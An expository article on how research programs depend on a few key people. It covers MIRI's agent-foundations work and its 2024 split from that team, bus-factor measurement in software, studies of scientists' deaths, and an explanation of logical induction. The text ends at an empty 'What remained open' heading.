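# Bus factor and the fate of founder-dependent alignment research programs

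## The research programs and the people they depended on

The bus factor of a project is the smallest number of people whose loss would stall it. At a bus factor of one, a single resignation or change of interest is enough to do that. Several of the mathematical research programs in AI alignment each depended on one or two people to build and sustain them, and some of those people have since moved to other work or lost the institution that paid them.

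AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including those more capable than their overseers, to pursue the aims people intend. Most of the field studies existing models. Agent foundations, its mathematical branch, studies what agents are and how they can reason, choose and trust, regardless of their hardware or training method. For about a decade, this research was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that turned to alignment around 2003.

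An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. A robot or a person, for example, lives in a world that is larger than it and can change it. A chess program is not embedded in this sense, since nothing on the board can alter the program and the whole board fits in its memory. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant grouped the modeling problems that result from being embedded under the name "embedded world-models" and gave logical uncertainty as a central example.

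Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a statement follows from what the reasoner already knows. For example, anyone who knows the definition of pi has enough information to work out whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7. Nobody has done the calculation, so a probability of one tenth seems sensible. But standard probability theory rules that answer out, because it requires probability 1 for whatever the reasoner's premises imply and 0 for whatever they contradict, as if the reasoner had already finished every deduction. An embedded agent can never finish them all because its time and memory are limited.

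Garrabrant led or founded three frameworks in this area: logical induction (2016), on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements; Cartesian frames (2020), on the boundary between agent and world; and finite factored sets (2021), on time and causation.

### Frameworks, agendas and the states they end up in

A framework is a set of definitions and theorems that its makers want others to build on. Its architect is the person who set it up and chooses its problems. An agenda is the framework plus its motivation, its open problems and a view of which problem comes next. The distinction matters most when the architect stops working on it, because the framework is already on paper but the architect may never have written down what should come next.

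MIRI used the word "agenda" more loosely. Its first, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), set out a range of problem areas with no single framework behind them. The heading "highly reliable agent designs" covered realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself). Separate chapters covered value specification and designs that tolerate their builders' errors. Another section explained why Soares and Fallenstein had picked these problems.

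Once an architect turns away, a framework can be in one of four states:

- Continued: people in contact with the architect keep producing new results, without a long gap. The test is a recent result that would make no sense without the framework's definitions. A mention among related work does not count.
- Completed: the question that the framework's founders stated has an answer. The test is to take that question from the founding paper and look for the theorem that settles it. Silence afterwards is no loss.
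- Superseded: a later framework has taken over the questions. Here one must be able to name the successor and find the old open problems among its own.
- Dormant: the framework has stated open problems, and nobody has published on them for some years.

The tests can give mixed results, because a framework may settle its main question and leave smaller ones open. "Some years" is also necessarily vague, because a one-year gap means very little in mathematics, where a single paper can take longer than that. Dormancy refers only to publications, so private notes and conversations do not count. New results that build on a framework after a dormant period count as a revival.

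### MIRI's course from 2013 to 2024

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its agent foundations work, and it prioritized the new, engineering-heavy directions for the next three years. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) appealed for software engineers to join and explained that the institute would no longer disclose its results by default. Outsiders could read Garrabrant's frameworks, but they could not continue a program whose results they had never seen, so only MIRI's own staff could have carried on the 2017 directions.

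MIRI pursued the new directions until the end of 2020. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and announced that the institute was scaling the work back. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in the full update that the push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI did not scale back for lack of money. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) cited a projected budget of about $6.8 million for the year, and MIRI described its funding as good enough to skip the winter fundraiser.

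MIRI cut back only the 2017 directions, so work on agent foundations, which they had displaced, continued. MIRI chose Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting research it had written up publicly in the year of the cutback. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning under deep uncertainty by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. But agent foundations did not become MIRI's top priority again. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI gave both programs what it called smaller-scale support while its leaders looked for a better plan.

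MIRI settled on a strategy in 2023, and Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, described it in an update in January 2024. The first priority was policy, where MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Communications would support that goal, and research would probably rank below both. Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than it had expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could produce theory useful to regulators. Bourgon still promised that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team.

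About half a year later, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant. The institute announced that the team would leave at the end of June 2024 and that its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic as AI capabilities advanced that such work would yield significant results soon enough. In a fall 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

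MIRI said its senior leaders had considered two alternatives to a split. One was to have the team work on different problems. The other was to make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, using MIRI's legal status and administration but funded by donations earmarked for the group. AI Impacts, a forecasting group, already had such an arrangement. The leaders concluded that a split made the most sense. In the announcement, MIRI gave no further reason for rejecting either alternative. It praised the team's "stellar work" and did not criticize the results.

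Outside opinion on the decision was divided. One objection was that a pause in AI development is valuable because of what researchers do with the extra time, so an organization campaigning for a pause has good reason to fund this kind of theory. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the split but changed his mind after talking to the team's members. He argued that an independent group could raise its own money and set its own agenda instead of staying in an organization that had lost hope in the work.

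### Three ways to lose an architect

MIRI's history contains a case of each of the ways in which a program can lose the person it depends on.

Soares is the clearest example of a change of focus. He co-wrote the 2014 agenda, then shifted to the 2017 directions and later to other priorities, staying at MIRI throughout. In 2018, as MIRI noted at the time, Garrabrant took over part of his role, predicting how much progress each research area would make. When an architect changes focus, he is still around to answer questions and may even keep funding the work, as Soares in effect did until 2024.

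MIRI had a second agenda, on alignment for advanced machine learning systems, and cancelled it when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left, according to *Agent foundations*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki. The wiki is a secondary source and gives the sequence of events in half a sentence. If this account is right, the agenda had a bus factor of at most two, even though MIRI had other capable mathematicians on staff.

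The parting of June 2024 illustrates the loss of funding, though it is a mixed case because for the sponsors it was a change of focus. The researchers continued their work after leaving MIRI, but they had lost the employer that paid for it. Replacing that employer proved difficult. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied on behalf of several former team members to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of alignment research. According to one person involved, they received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers went on applying for money individually. That raises the risk for each line of work, since a researcher on a personal grant has no colleague whose job it is to take over.

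### What was alive in 2025

An annual survey by Arb Research, a consultancy, is the broadest public check on which theoretical programs are active. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to November 30, 2025, and its *Theory* chapter lists nine active lines of work. The publication counts below include blog posts as well as papers, and the staff figures are Arb Research's estimates of full-time equivalents.

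| Line of work | Aim | Works listed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Exact definitions of agency, optimization, decisions and concepts | 10 | no estimate |
| Tiling agents | Self-modification that preserves an agent's goals | 4 | 1–10 |
| High-Actuation Spaces | Ways to infer goals that do not depend on what a system runs on | 7 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works, given enough resources | 4 | 5–10 |
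| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of neural networks that predict rare, extreme behavior | 5 | 1–10 |
| Behavior alignment theory | Formal predictions about future systems, such as whether they seek power | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to building systems that accept correction | 9 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of concepts and of translation between different sets of them | 10 | 1–10 |
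| The Learning-Theoretic Agenda | A mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs | 6 | 3 |

The nine counts add up to 65 of the survey's roughly 800 links, and at least one paper appears under two headings. Sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a neural network, has 44 entries alone. Arb Research also names few researchers in the theory lines, with one under tiling agents, one under "other corrigibility" and three under the Learning-Theoretic Agenda. These lists are samples, so they do not measure the bus factor, but they are consistent with programs that depend on one to three people.

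None of Garrabrant's three frameworks has its own entry in Arb Research's survey. They are also missing from its list of agendas that were silent that year, such as QACI, a mathematical alignment proposal from the small organization Orthogonal, and from its "graveyard" of three agendas known to be inactive. These absences are weak evidence about whether the frameworks are still in use. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and they warn in *Methodology* that the omission of a paper or researcher is little indication of relevance. They did ask the people behind most of the silent and inactive agendas whether they had missed anything. In 2025 they also changed their headings to be "less charisma-based" and grouped work by type of solution, so a framework can lose its founder's name and be absorbed into a larger category while people are still using it. The entries also contain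 some errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company that the survey covers, found that the titles listed for its work did not exist, although the links were correct.

The public record of the former MIRI team shows that regrouping. Abram Demski, who wrote the *Embedded Agency* sequence with Garrabrant, is the only researcher named under tiling agents. Sam Eisenstat, another longtime MIRI researcher, is listed under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. The natural abstractions heading includes work on condensation (a new theory of concepts) and a paper on factored space models, which grew out of finite factored sets. Garrabrant is not listed as a researcher under any of the nine lines. He is mentioned in the epigraph to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, where Demski recalls that research partnerships in AI safety had tended to drift apart over his decade in the field,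 until a conversation with Garrabrant one spring changed the direction of his own work.

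## What a bus factor measures, and what happens when key people leave

The term comes from the question of what a team would do if a bus hit one of its members. The bus stands for any sudden departure or absence, such as for a new job or parental leave. In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked on the mailing list for the Python programming language whether the language would survive without its creator, Guido van Rossum. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on one man. Python has since gained a large community of developers, and its bus factor is now greater than one.

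An older version of Wikipedia's article *Bus factor* explains the definition with a team of 30 people who make bread. Ten of them can mix the ingredients, all 30 can knead the dough and five can bake. The team can't make bread without those five, so its bus factor is 5. The bus factor depends on how many people have the scarcest essential skill, and hardly at all on the size of the team.

The same article mentions a rare alternative definition, which counts the people who are each indispensable on their own. The bread team scores zero by that definition, since any one baker can leave without stopping production. Zero is the best score there, but under the usual definition a low number means high risk.

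Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to make the usual definition precise. Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor* that some ask how many people can safely leave, while others look for the smallest group whose departure would stall the project. If "safely" means that the project survives no matter who leaves, the two answers differ by one. The bread team can lose any four people, but losing a fifth may stop it. If one may choose who leaves, as many as 29 of the 30 could go, provided the person who stays can mix, knead and bake. That figure is useless as a warning, because nobody gets to choose who leaves.

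### Counting authors

Researchers have mostly measured bus factors in software, where version control systems record who changed each file and when. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, introduced a method that many later studies use ("truck factor" is another name for the same thing). It first lists the project's own source files, leaving out documentation and code copied from elsewhere, and merges the different names under which one developer may appear. It then gives each developer a score for each file:

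score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. Creating a file counts for about as much as seven later changes. Developers count as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so a file can have several authors. Authorship is meant to show who could maintain the file from now on, regardless of who first wrote it.

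The last step is a greedy algorithm, which makes the best immediate choice each time without looking ahead. It removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next most prolific, and so on, until more than half the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the estimated bus factor.

The same procedure works for mathematics. Suppose a framework consists of ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones), and a person counts as an author of a lemma if they know it well enough to repair or extend it. A alone knows six of the lemmas, A and B both know another two, and C alone knows the last two. A knows the most, with eight. Once A leaves, only four lemmas still have an author, which is fewer than half, so the bus factor is 1.

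Now suppose B learns two of A's six lemmas. After A leaves, B knows four and C knows two, so six of the ten still have an author and the algorithm continues. It removes B next, which leaves only C's two, so the bus factor is now 2. Learning just one of A's lemmas would have been enough, because five of ten is not fewer than half. That one lemma would double the bus factor, although A's departure would still leave half the framework with no one who knows it. The 50% cutoff is a convention, and with numbers this small, the result is very sensitive to it.

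The greedy step can also overestimate the bus factor. Suppose A and D both know the same four lemmas, B alone knows three others and C alone knows the remaining three. The algorithm removes A, then D, and then either B or C, for a bus factor of 3. But losing only B and C leaves six lemmas without an author, so the true minimum is 2. Someone who knows fewer lemmas can be more critical if nobody else knows them. Piccolo (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Heuristics for Bus-Factor Estimation*, tested the greedy rule on more than 1,000 artificial projects and found that it can severely inflate the estimate. Researchers use such shortcuts because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

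The choice of what to count affects the bus factor even more. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, but only 2 when they left the recipes out. A research program could similarly look safer than it is if every blog post that applies its definitions counted as much as a proof.

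Files also record only some of what people know. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade and Tüzün, 2022) surveyed 269 engineers about how knowledge spreads in their teams, then added data on code reviews and meetings to the estimate. This predicted both the bus factor and the key people slightly better than the 2016 method did. In mathematics, someone who has discussed a framework for months may be able to continue it without having coauthored any papers. Authorship records can also overstate what someone knows. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that when code is old enough, even its original author has to approach it as if it were new. By the same reasoning, an architect who has been away for years may no longer count as a full author.

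### Software projects that lost their main developers

Low bus factors are normal in open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Of the 133 popular projects in the 2016 paper by Avelino and colleagues, 34% had a bus factor of 1 and 31% had a bus factor of 2. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects, and in 96.48% of them a single developer made at least half of the commits (recorded sets of changes). A collection that large naturally includes many personal projects that never had a second contributor.

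Many developers doubt that these numbers mean danger. Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the study had identified. Developers of 27 projects disagreed, those of 24 agreed, those of six partly agreed, and five more answers were unclear. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. Some also said that losing the author of a very stable file is not a great concern, since nobody may ever need to change it.

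Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, checked how often somebody took over. They selected 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting such code, and computed each project's bus factor year by year. They treated developers as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They considered a project to have survived if, after losing all its main developers, it gained at least one new developer important enough for the algorithm to count. Of these projects, 57% had a bus factor of 1 and 25% had a bus factor of 2.

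Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on a much larger sample that included smaller projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 of the most popular | 36,464 with at least 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and 10 contributors |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
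| Recoveries that rested on one new main developer | 86% | 96% |

The gap between 16% and 90% is too large for popularity alone to explain. Avelino and colleagues removed projects that described themselves as unmaintained, and they could detect a departure only if someone else kept committing afterwards. Nourry and colleagues describe a simpler rule that requires only a year without commits, so a project that everyone left because it was finished would seem to count as abandoned. Projects that recovered were younger than the rest in the smaller study but older in the larger one. In both studies, most projects did not recover, even though the code was public and anyone was free to continue it.

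The studies also agree that recovery usually takes only one person. In the 2019 study, 52% of the surviving projects recovered entirely through people who had contributed before the loss, and newcomers played a part in the other 48%. Of the new main developers, 64% arrived within a year of the loss, 23% in the second year, 10% in the third and 2% in the fourth. Revival may take longer for scientific papers, since some "sleeping" papers first attract real attention decades after publication.

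Avelino and colleagues wrote to the new main developers to ask what had helped them, and received 33 replies. About half of those who gave a motive, 17 people, had taken over because they used the software themselves. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had made it easier, more than mentioned any technical feature. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and lack of permission to change the main copy of the code (five), sometimes because the only people who could grant it had disappeared. The survey included only people who had succeeded, so it cannot show whether friendly owners make success more likely.

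Some activity also continued in projects that did not survive, with a median of 126 further commits, against 505 in those that survived. The commits in the failed projects came from minor contributors, none of whom became a main developer. Much the same happens in research when people keep citing a framework and writing introductions to it after everyone has stopped proving new theorems with it.

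### What an agenda has to lose

Software needs upkeep because the systems around it change, and a program that nobody touches for ten years may no longer run. Counting the maintainers of a theorem measures very little, because a theorem doesn't need upkeep. If everyone who had worked on logical induction left the field, its proofs would still be valid, and a patient reader could still check them.

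An agenda is more fragile, because it also requires people who can state its open problems precisely, judgement about which problems are worth solving, and money to pay the researchers. Each of these has its own bus factor. For example, three people might be able to state the problems while only one can tell which approaches are promising, and one foundation may pay all three people. If the agenda stalls when any one of these requirements is missing, its overall bus factor is the lowest of the individual ones.

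If five researchers all depend on one funder, and any of them could continue the agenda alone, the bus factor is 5 for knowledge and judgement but 1 for money. Avelino and colleagues describe a similar case, the Point Cloud Library, a large software project with a bus factor of 6. All six main developers had stopped contributing by June 2015, and the nonprofit that supported the project had stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. Avelino and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other, but the case shows why a bus factor of 6 can be less reassuring than it looks. A bus factor is the number of people who would have to leave for a project to stall. It doesn't measure how likely they are to leave together, and a shared employer makes that much more likely.

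But a funder can also make a team less vulnerable to departures. A developer of IPython, a tool for interactive programming, told Avelino and colleagues that if the four main people left, the project would hire others. This only works if the funder is committed to the project and would replace people who leave. A funder may instead withdraw, as MIRI did from its Agent Foundations team in 2024.

The other hard case is an architect who disappears but leaves every paper behind. No documents are missing, but the greedy algorithm counts authors, so the bus factor is 1 if the architect is the only author of every lemma. The framework is intact, but the agenda stalls unless someone else can say what to try next and recognize a good answer. Part of that ability is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but do not state in their papers.

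Even a full count of who knows which lemma can fail to show who connects the parts of a project. Piccolo and colleagues describe an imaginary project with nine people and four tasks. One person works on all four tasks, and the other eight work in pairs, one pair per task. The bus factor is 7 under the 50% rule, because the project would have to lose the central person and both specialists on three of the tasks before more than half the tasks had nobody. Yet once the central person leaves, no one connects the four remaining pairs. Piccolo and colleagues call this person an integrator. They propose a different measure, which tracks the largest group of tasks still connected by shared people as members leave one after another, and which gives 2.25 for the same project. An architect is often an integrator, since he may be the only one who sees how a theorem about probability bears on a problem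 about agents.

Documentation helps when a project loses a main developer. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers for their 2016 paper, 36 answers named documentation as something that would soften such a loss, compared with 15 for an active community, the next most common answer. Homebrew-Cask had already lost its main developer and was doing well, which a member attributed to thorough documentation and to developers who were ready to teach newcomers the project's rules. The vanished architect leaves documentation but no one to teach newcomers.

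### When eminent scientists die

It is hard to measure what a field loses when a researcher leaves, because people usually leave for a reason. If someone abandons a topic that has stopped producing results, their departure does not cause the decline that follows. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying losses of researchers that were unrelated to how the research was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang; working paper 2008, journal version 2010) used sudden deaths to study how losing an elite scientist affects coauthors' output. The economists started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 had died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists compared these scientists' coauthors on the faculties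 of US medical schools (5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs) with similar coauthors of elite scientists who were still alive. They counted each coauthor's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, which fits a gradual loss of ideas better than grief. Output fell most, by 12.2%, among coauthors whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's. Coauthors at the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and coauthors of scientists with good connections to the main government funder, the National Institutes of Health, did no worse than other coauthors. The economists concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out some forms of lost influence, such as favors from journal editors. The effect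 was larger for younger coauthors and indistinguishable from zero for those with more than 25 years of experience.

The fall of 5 to 8% is modest, but it covers everything a coauthor published, including work unrelated to the dead scientist's. For a program that depends on its founder, the narrower question is what happens to the topic itself. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin addressed it in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), with a larger sample of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, this time including deaths after a long illness. For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they collected the articles closest to it in subject, using an algorithm that ignores who cites or works with whom. They treated each collection as a small subfield and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones around scientists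 who were still alive. Their counts excluded the eminent scientists' own papers.

Papers by former collaborators in these subfields fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the dead scientist rose by 8.6%. After five years, the rise had fully made up for the fall. Most of the new work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the dead scientist's work.

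So the topic survived, but the star's own approach declined. The collaborators best placed to continue it published less in the area, and the newcomers brought other methods. In the terms used for alignment frameworks, this looks more like the beginning of supersession than continuation. The number of papers on a topic can therefore stay high after its founding framework has fallen out of use. Together, the two studies suggest that many collaborators moved to other subjects, since their output fell much more within the subfield than overall, though the studies' samples and measures differ.

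Few of the 452 dead scientists had been in a position to keep newcomers out, since only three had sat on NIH grant panels in their last five years and three had edited journals. The rise in outside work was largest where the dead scientist had been most eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The rise seemed smaller in close-knit subfields and where former collaborators controlled funding, although many of those differences were not statistically significant. The newcomers did not publish more in total but shifted their work from other subfields.

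Unlike a colleague who dies, one who is dismissed may still answer letters. From 1933, the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, whatever the state of their research. Some departments lost many people and others none, and the economist Fabian Waldinger used this difference to study those who stayed. Among physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no sign that losing good colleagues in the same department made the remaining scientists less productive. This fits the finding that when a star scientist died, coauthors who had shared an institution with the star suffered no greater loss than other coauthors. But mathematics doctoral students whose departments lost strong professors went on to have weaker careers. The damage may therefore appear only years later, as a shortage of people trained to continue the work.

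### How far the results carry over

Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are exceptionally small. They suggest that fields in which people work alone or in very small groups might change direction with less friction, which would make succession easier, but they did not test this.

The subfields in their study were not large. Outsiders published an average of about 3.3 articles a year in each, fewer than the four to ten works that Arb Research listed for each theoretical line in alignment in 2025. But those subfields could draw on a much larger pool of researchers. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move into a neighboring subfield when an opening appeared. Agent foundations has perhaps a few dozen researchers. If newcomers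 have to come from that same group, every person who takes up one framework leaves another. Mathematicians and computer scientists from outside could fill the gap, but they would first have to hear about the problems and find someone to pay them.

Averages are also less useful at this scale. In a subfield with 3.3 outside articles a year, a rise of 8.6% is one more article every three or four years. The economists could detect it because they had thousands of subfields to compare. In a framework with three active people, one person's decision to stay or go would have a much larger effect than that, and the average is almost no help in predicting that decision.

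The way people leave also differs. Economists study sudden deaths because they are not evidence about the quality of the research. An architect who stops because he no longer expects results in time tells potential successors what he thinks of the work, as Soares and Yudkowsky did when MIRI parted ways with its team. That could discourage newcomers more than a death would. But a living architect can answer questions, and the people who rescued software projects said friendly owners helped them most. He might also keep outsiders away just by being there, as the eminent biologists seem to have done. These studies cannot show which influence is stronger in a small mathematical field.

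The software studies are closer to alignment research in one respect, since a single new person was usually enough to keep a project going. That person tended to be a user who needed the code and would notice when it broke. A theorem does not break, however, so someone who needs a result from finite factored sets can cite it and may never have a reason to work on the problems the framework's creator left open.

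## Logical induction and what followed it

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that every deduction has already been made, even for a distant digit of pi. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later proposals let a reasoner ignore an implication until someone had proved it, but didn't specify which probability to use until then. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to choose that probability.

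Researchers disagreed on what a solution would look like, so they listed properties that good reasoning should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17, but no method can have them all. For example, a computable method whose probabilities become consistent in the limit cannot also approach certainty in every general law as it checks more of the law's instances.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have two of the properties, and ten others followed as theorems. The first of the two was that a computer could carry it out. The second was a weak form of resistance to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. In the classical theory, a reasoner is safe from every Dutch book only if it obeys the laws of probability. That standard is too strict here, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one mathematical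 fact that the reasoner has not worked out. The researchers therefore considered only bookmakers with limited computing time, and required that none of them make unlimited profits at limited risk.

### The market and its traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and each list gives every statement a price between $0 and $1.

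Proofs come from a deductive process, which is a growing sequence of finite sets of statements, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ … For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should rise for provable statements long before their proofs appear.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. Traders must be efficient, meaning their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also depend continuously on prices, so a tiny price change never causes a sudden jump in an order.

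Most shares are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's wealth depends on what turns out to be true. Call an assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement a plausible world on day n if it respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. If Tᵢ is the trader's trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, then its possible net worths are the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n.

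A trader exploits the market if the plausible values of its holdings over time have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The most the trader can be down is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, each new share costs 50 cents and is immediately worth $1, so the trader's wealth grows without limit and the market is not a logical inductor.

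A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then produces "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if A and B each remain unprovable. A trader can find such a mispricing without knowing what the statements mean.

The continuity requirement lets the market price statements about itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance their orders. A trader whose orders vary continuously with price, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must place no order at some price in between.

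### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market meeting this definition exists for every deductive process, by building one from three components.

The market maker sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it receives in advance. Because the strategy is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which that day's trade cannot gain in any world. At those prices, the trader either places no order, buys at $1, or sells at $0. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The total gain over all days is then less than $1.

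The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a set amount in any plausible world. It doesn't change the orders of a trader that would have stayed within that budget anyway.

The trading firm combines all efficient traders into one. It takes them from a numbered list, adding trader k on day k with a separate version for each whole-dollar budget b. Each version trades with weight 2^−(k+b), so the version of trader 3 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/256. Even if every other version loses its whole budget, the firm loses less than $2 on them. If this version of trader 3 is up by $2,560, the firm is therefore up by at least $8. A trader with unlimited profits would give the firm unlimited profits too.

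Each day, the firm works out its strategy from past prices, and the market maker then sets prices against that strategy. The firm can gain at most $1 in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

This takes an enormous amount of computation. To test one list of prices, the market maker checks every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the statements in the firm's orders. With 30 statements, there are about a billion combinations per list, and the number of traders in the firm keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that has inspired practical ones.

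### A trader that profits from a wrong price

The digits of pi provide an example. Let the nth statement be that the digit of pi at a position given by the Ackermann function of n is a 7. The function grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digit in time. Assume that the digits look random to any efficient method, meaning that however a trader picks statements, even using past prices, 10% of those it picks turn out to be true in the long run.

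Suppose the market prices each new statement at 4 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles it, and then buys a share in the newest statement. After 1,000 settled purchases, it has spent $40 and received about $100, a profit of about 6 cents a share. An unlucky start may put it in debt, but only by a finite amount, because the fraction of purchases that win eventually stays near 10%. Its wealth has a lower limit but no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

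The trader must wait for shares to settle before buying more. Suppose it bought one every day, and only ten of its first 1,000 had settled, with one winner. In the worst plausible world all the others are worthless, so after spending $40 on shares its net worth would be $1 − $40 = −$39. If settlement took longer and longer, this figure could fall without limit, and the trader would not count as exploiting the market even though it was right about the odds. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total.

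The trader also has to adjust its orders gradually. With a margin of 5 cents, it buys nothing at 7.5 cents or more and a full share at 5 cents or less. At 6 cents it buys 0.6 of a share, or less if its limit requires. If the market kept charging 16 cents, a similar trader that sells would profit, because it would collect 16 cents for each share and pay out 10 cents on average. Since the same argument works for any margin, the price of the nth statement on day n must approach 10 cents. Once a digit is known, the price of its statement moves to $1 or $0.

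### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of the other properties follow the same pattern. If the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them. The price of each statement must converge, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

The most striking theorem concerns patterns. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however far off its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. Similarly, if exactly one of three statements is true in every case, their prices come to add up to $1 before anyone knows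 which is true.

The limiting price of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but its wealth would grow without limit in the plausible worlds where the statement is true. Logical inductors also come to price statements about their own current prices accurately, and in a precise sense they treat their future prices as more reliable than their present ones.

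All of this holds only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. There is also no computable formula for how long it takes the price of a given theorem to come close to $1. If there were, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and logicians have known since the 1930s that this is impossible.

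### What remained open

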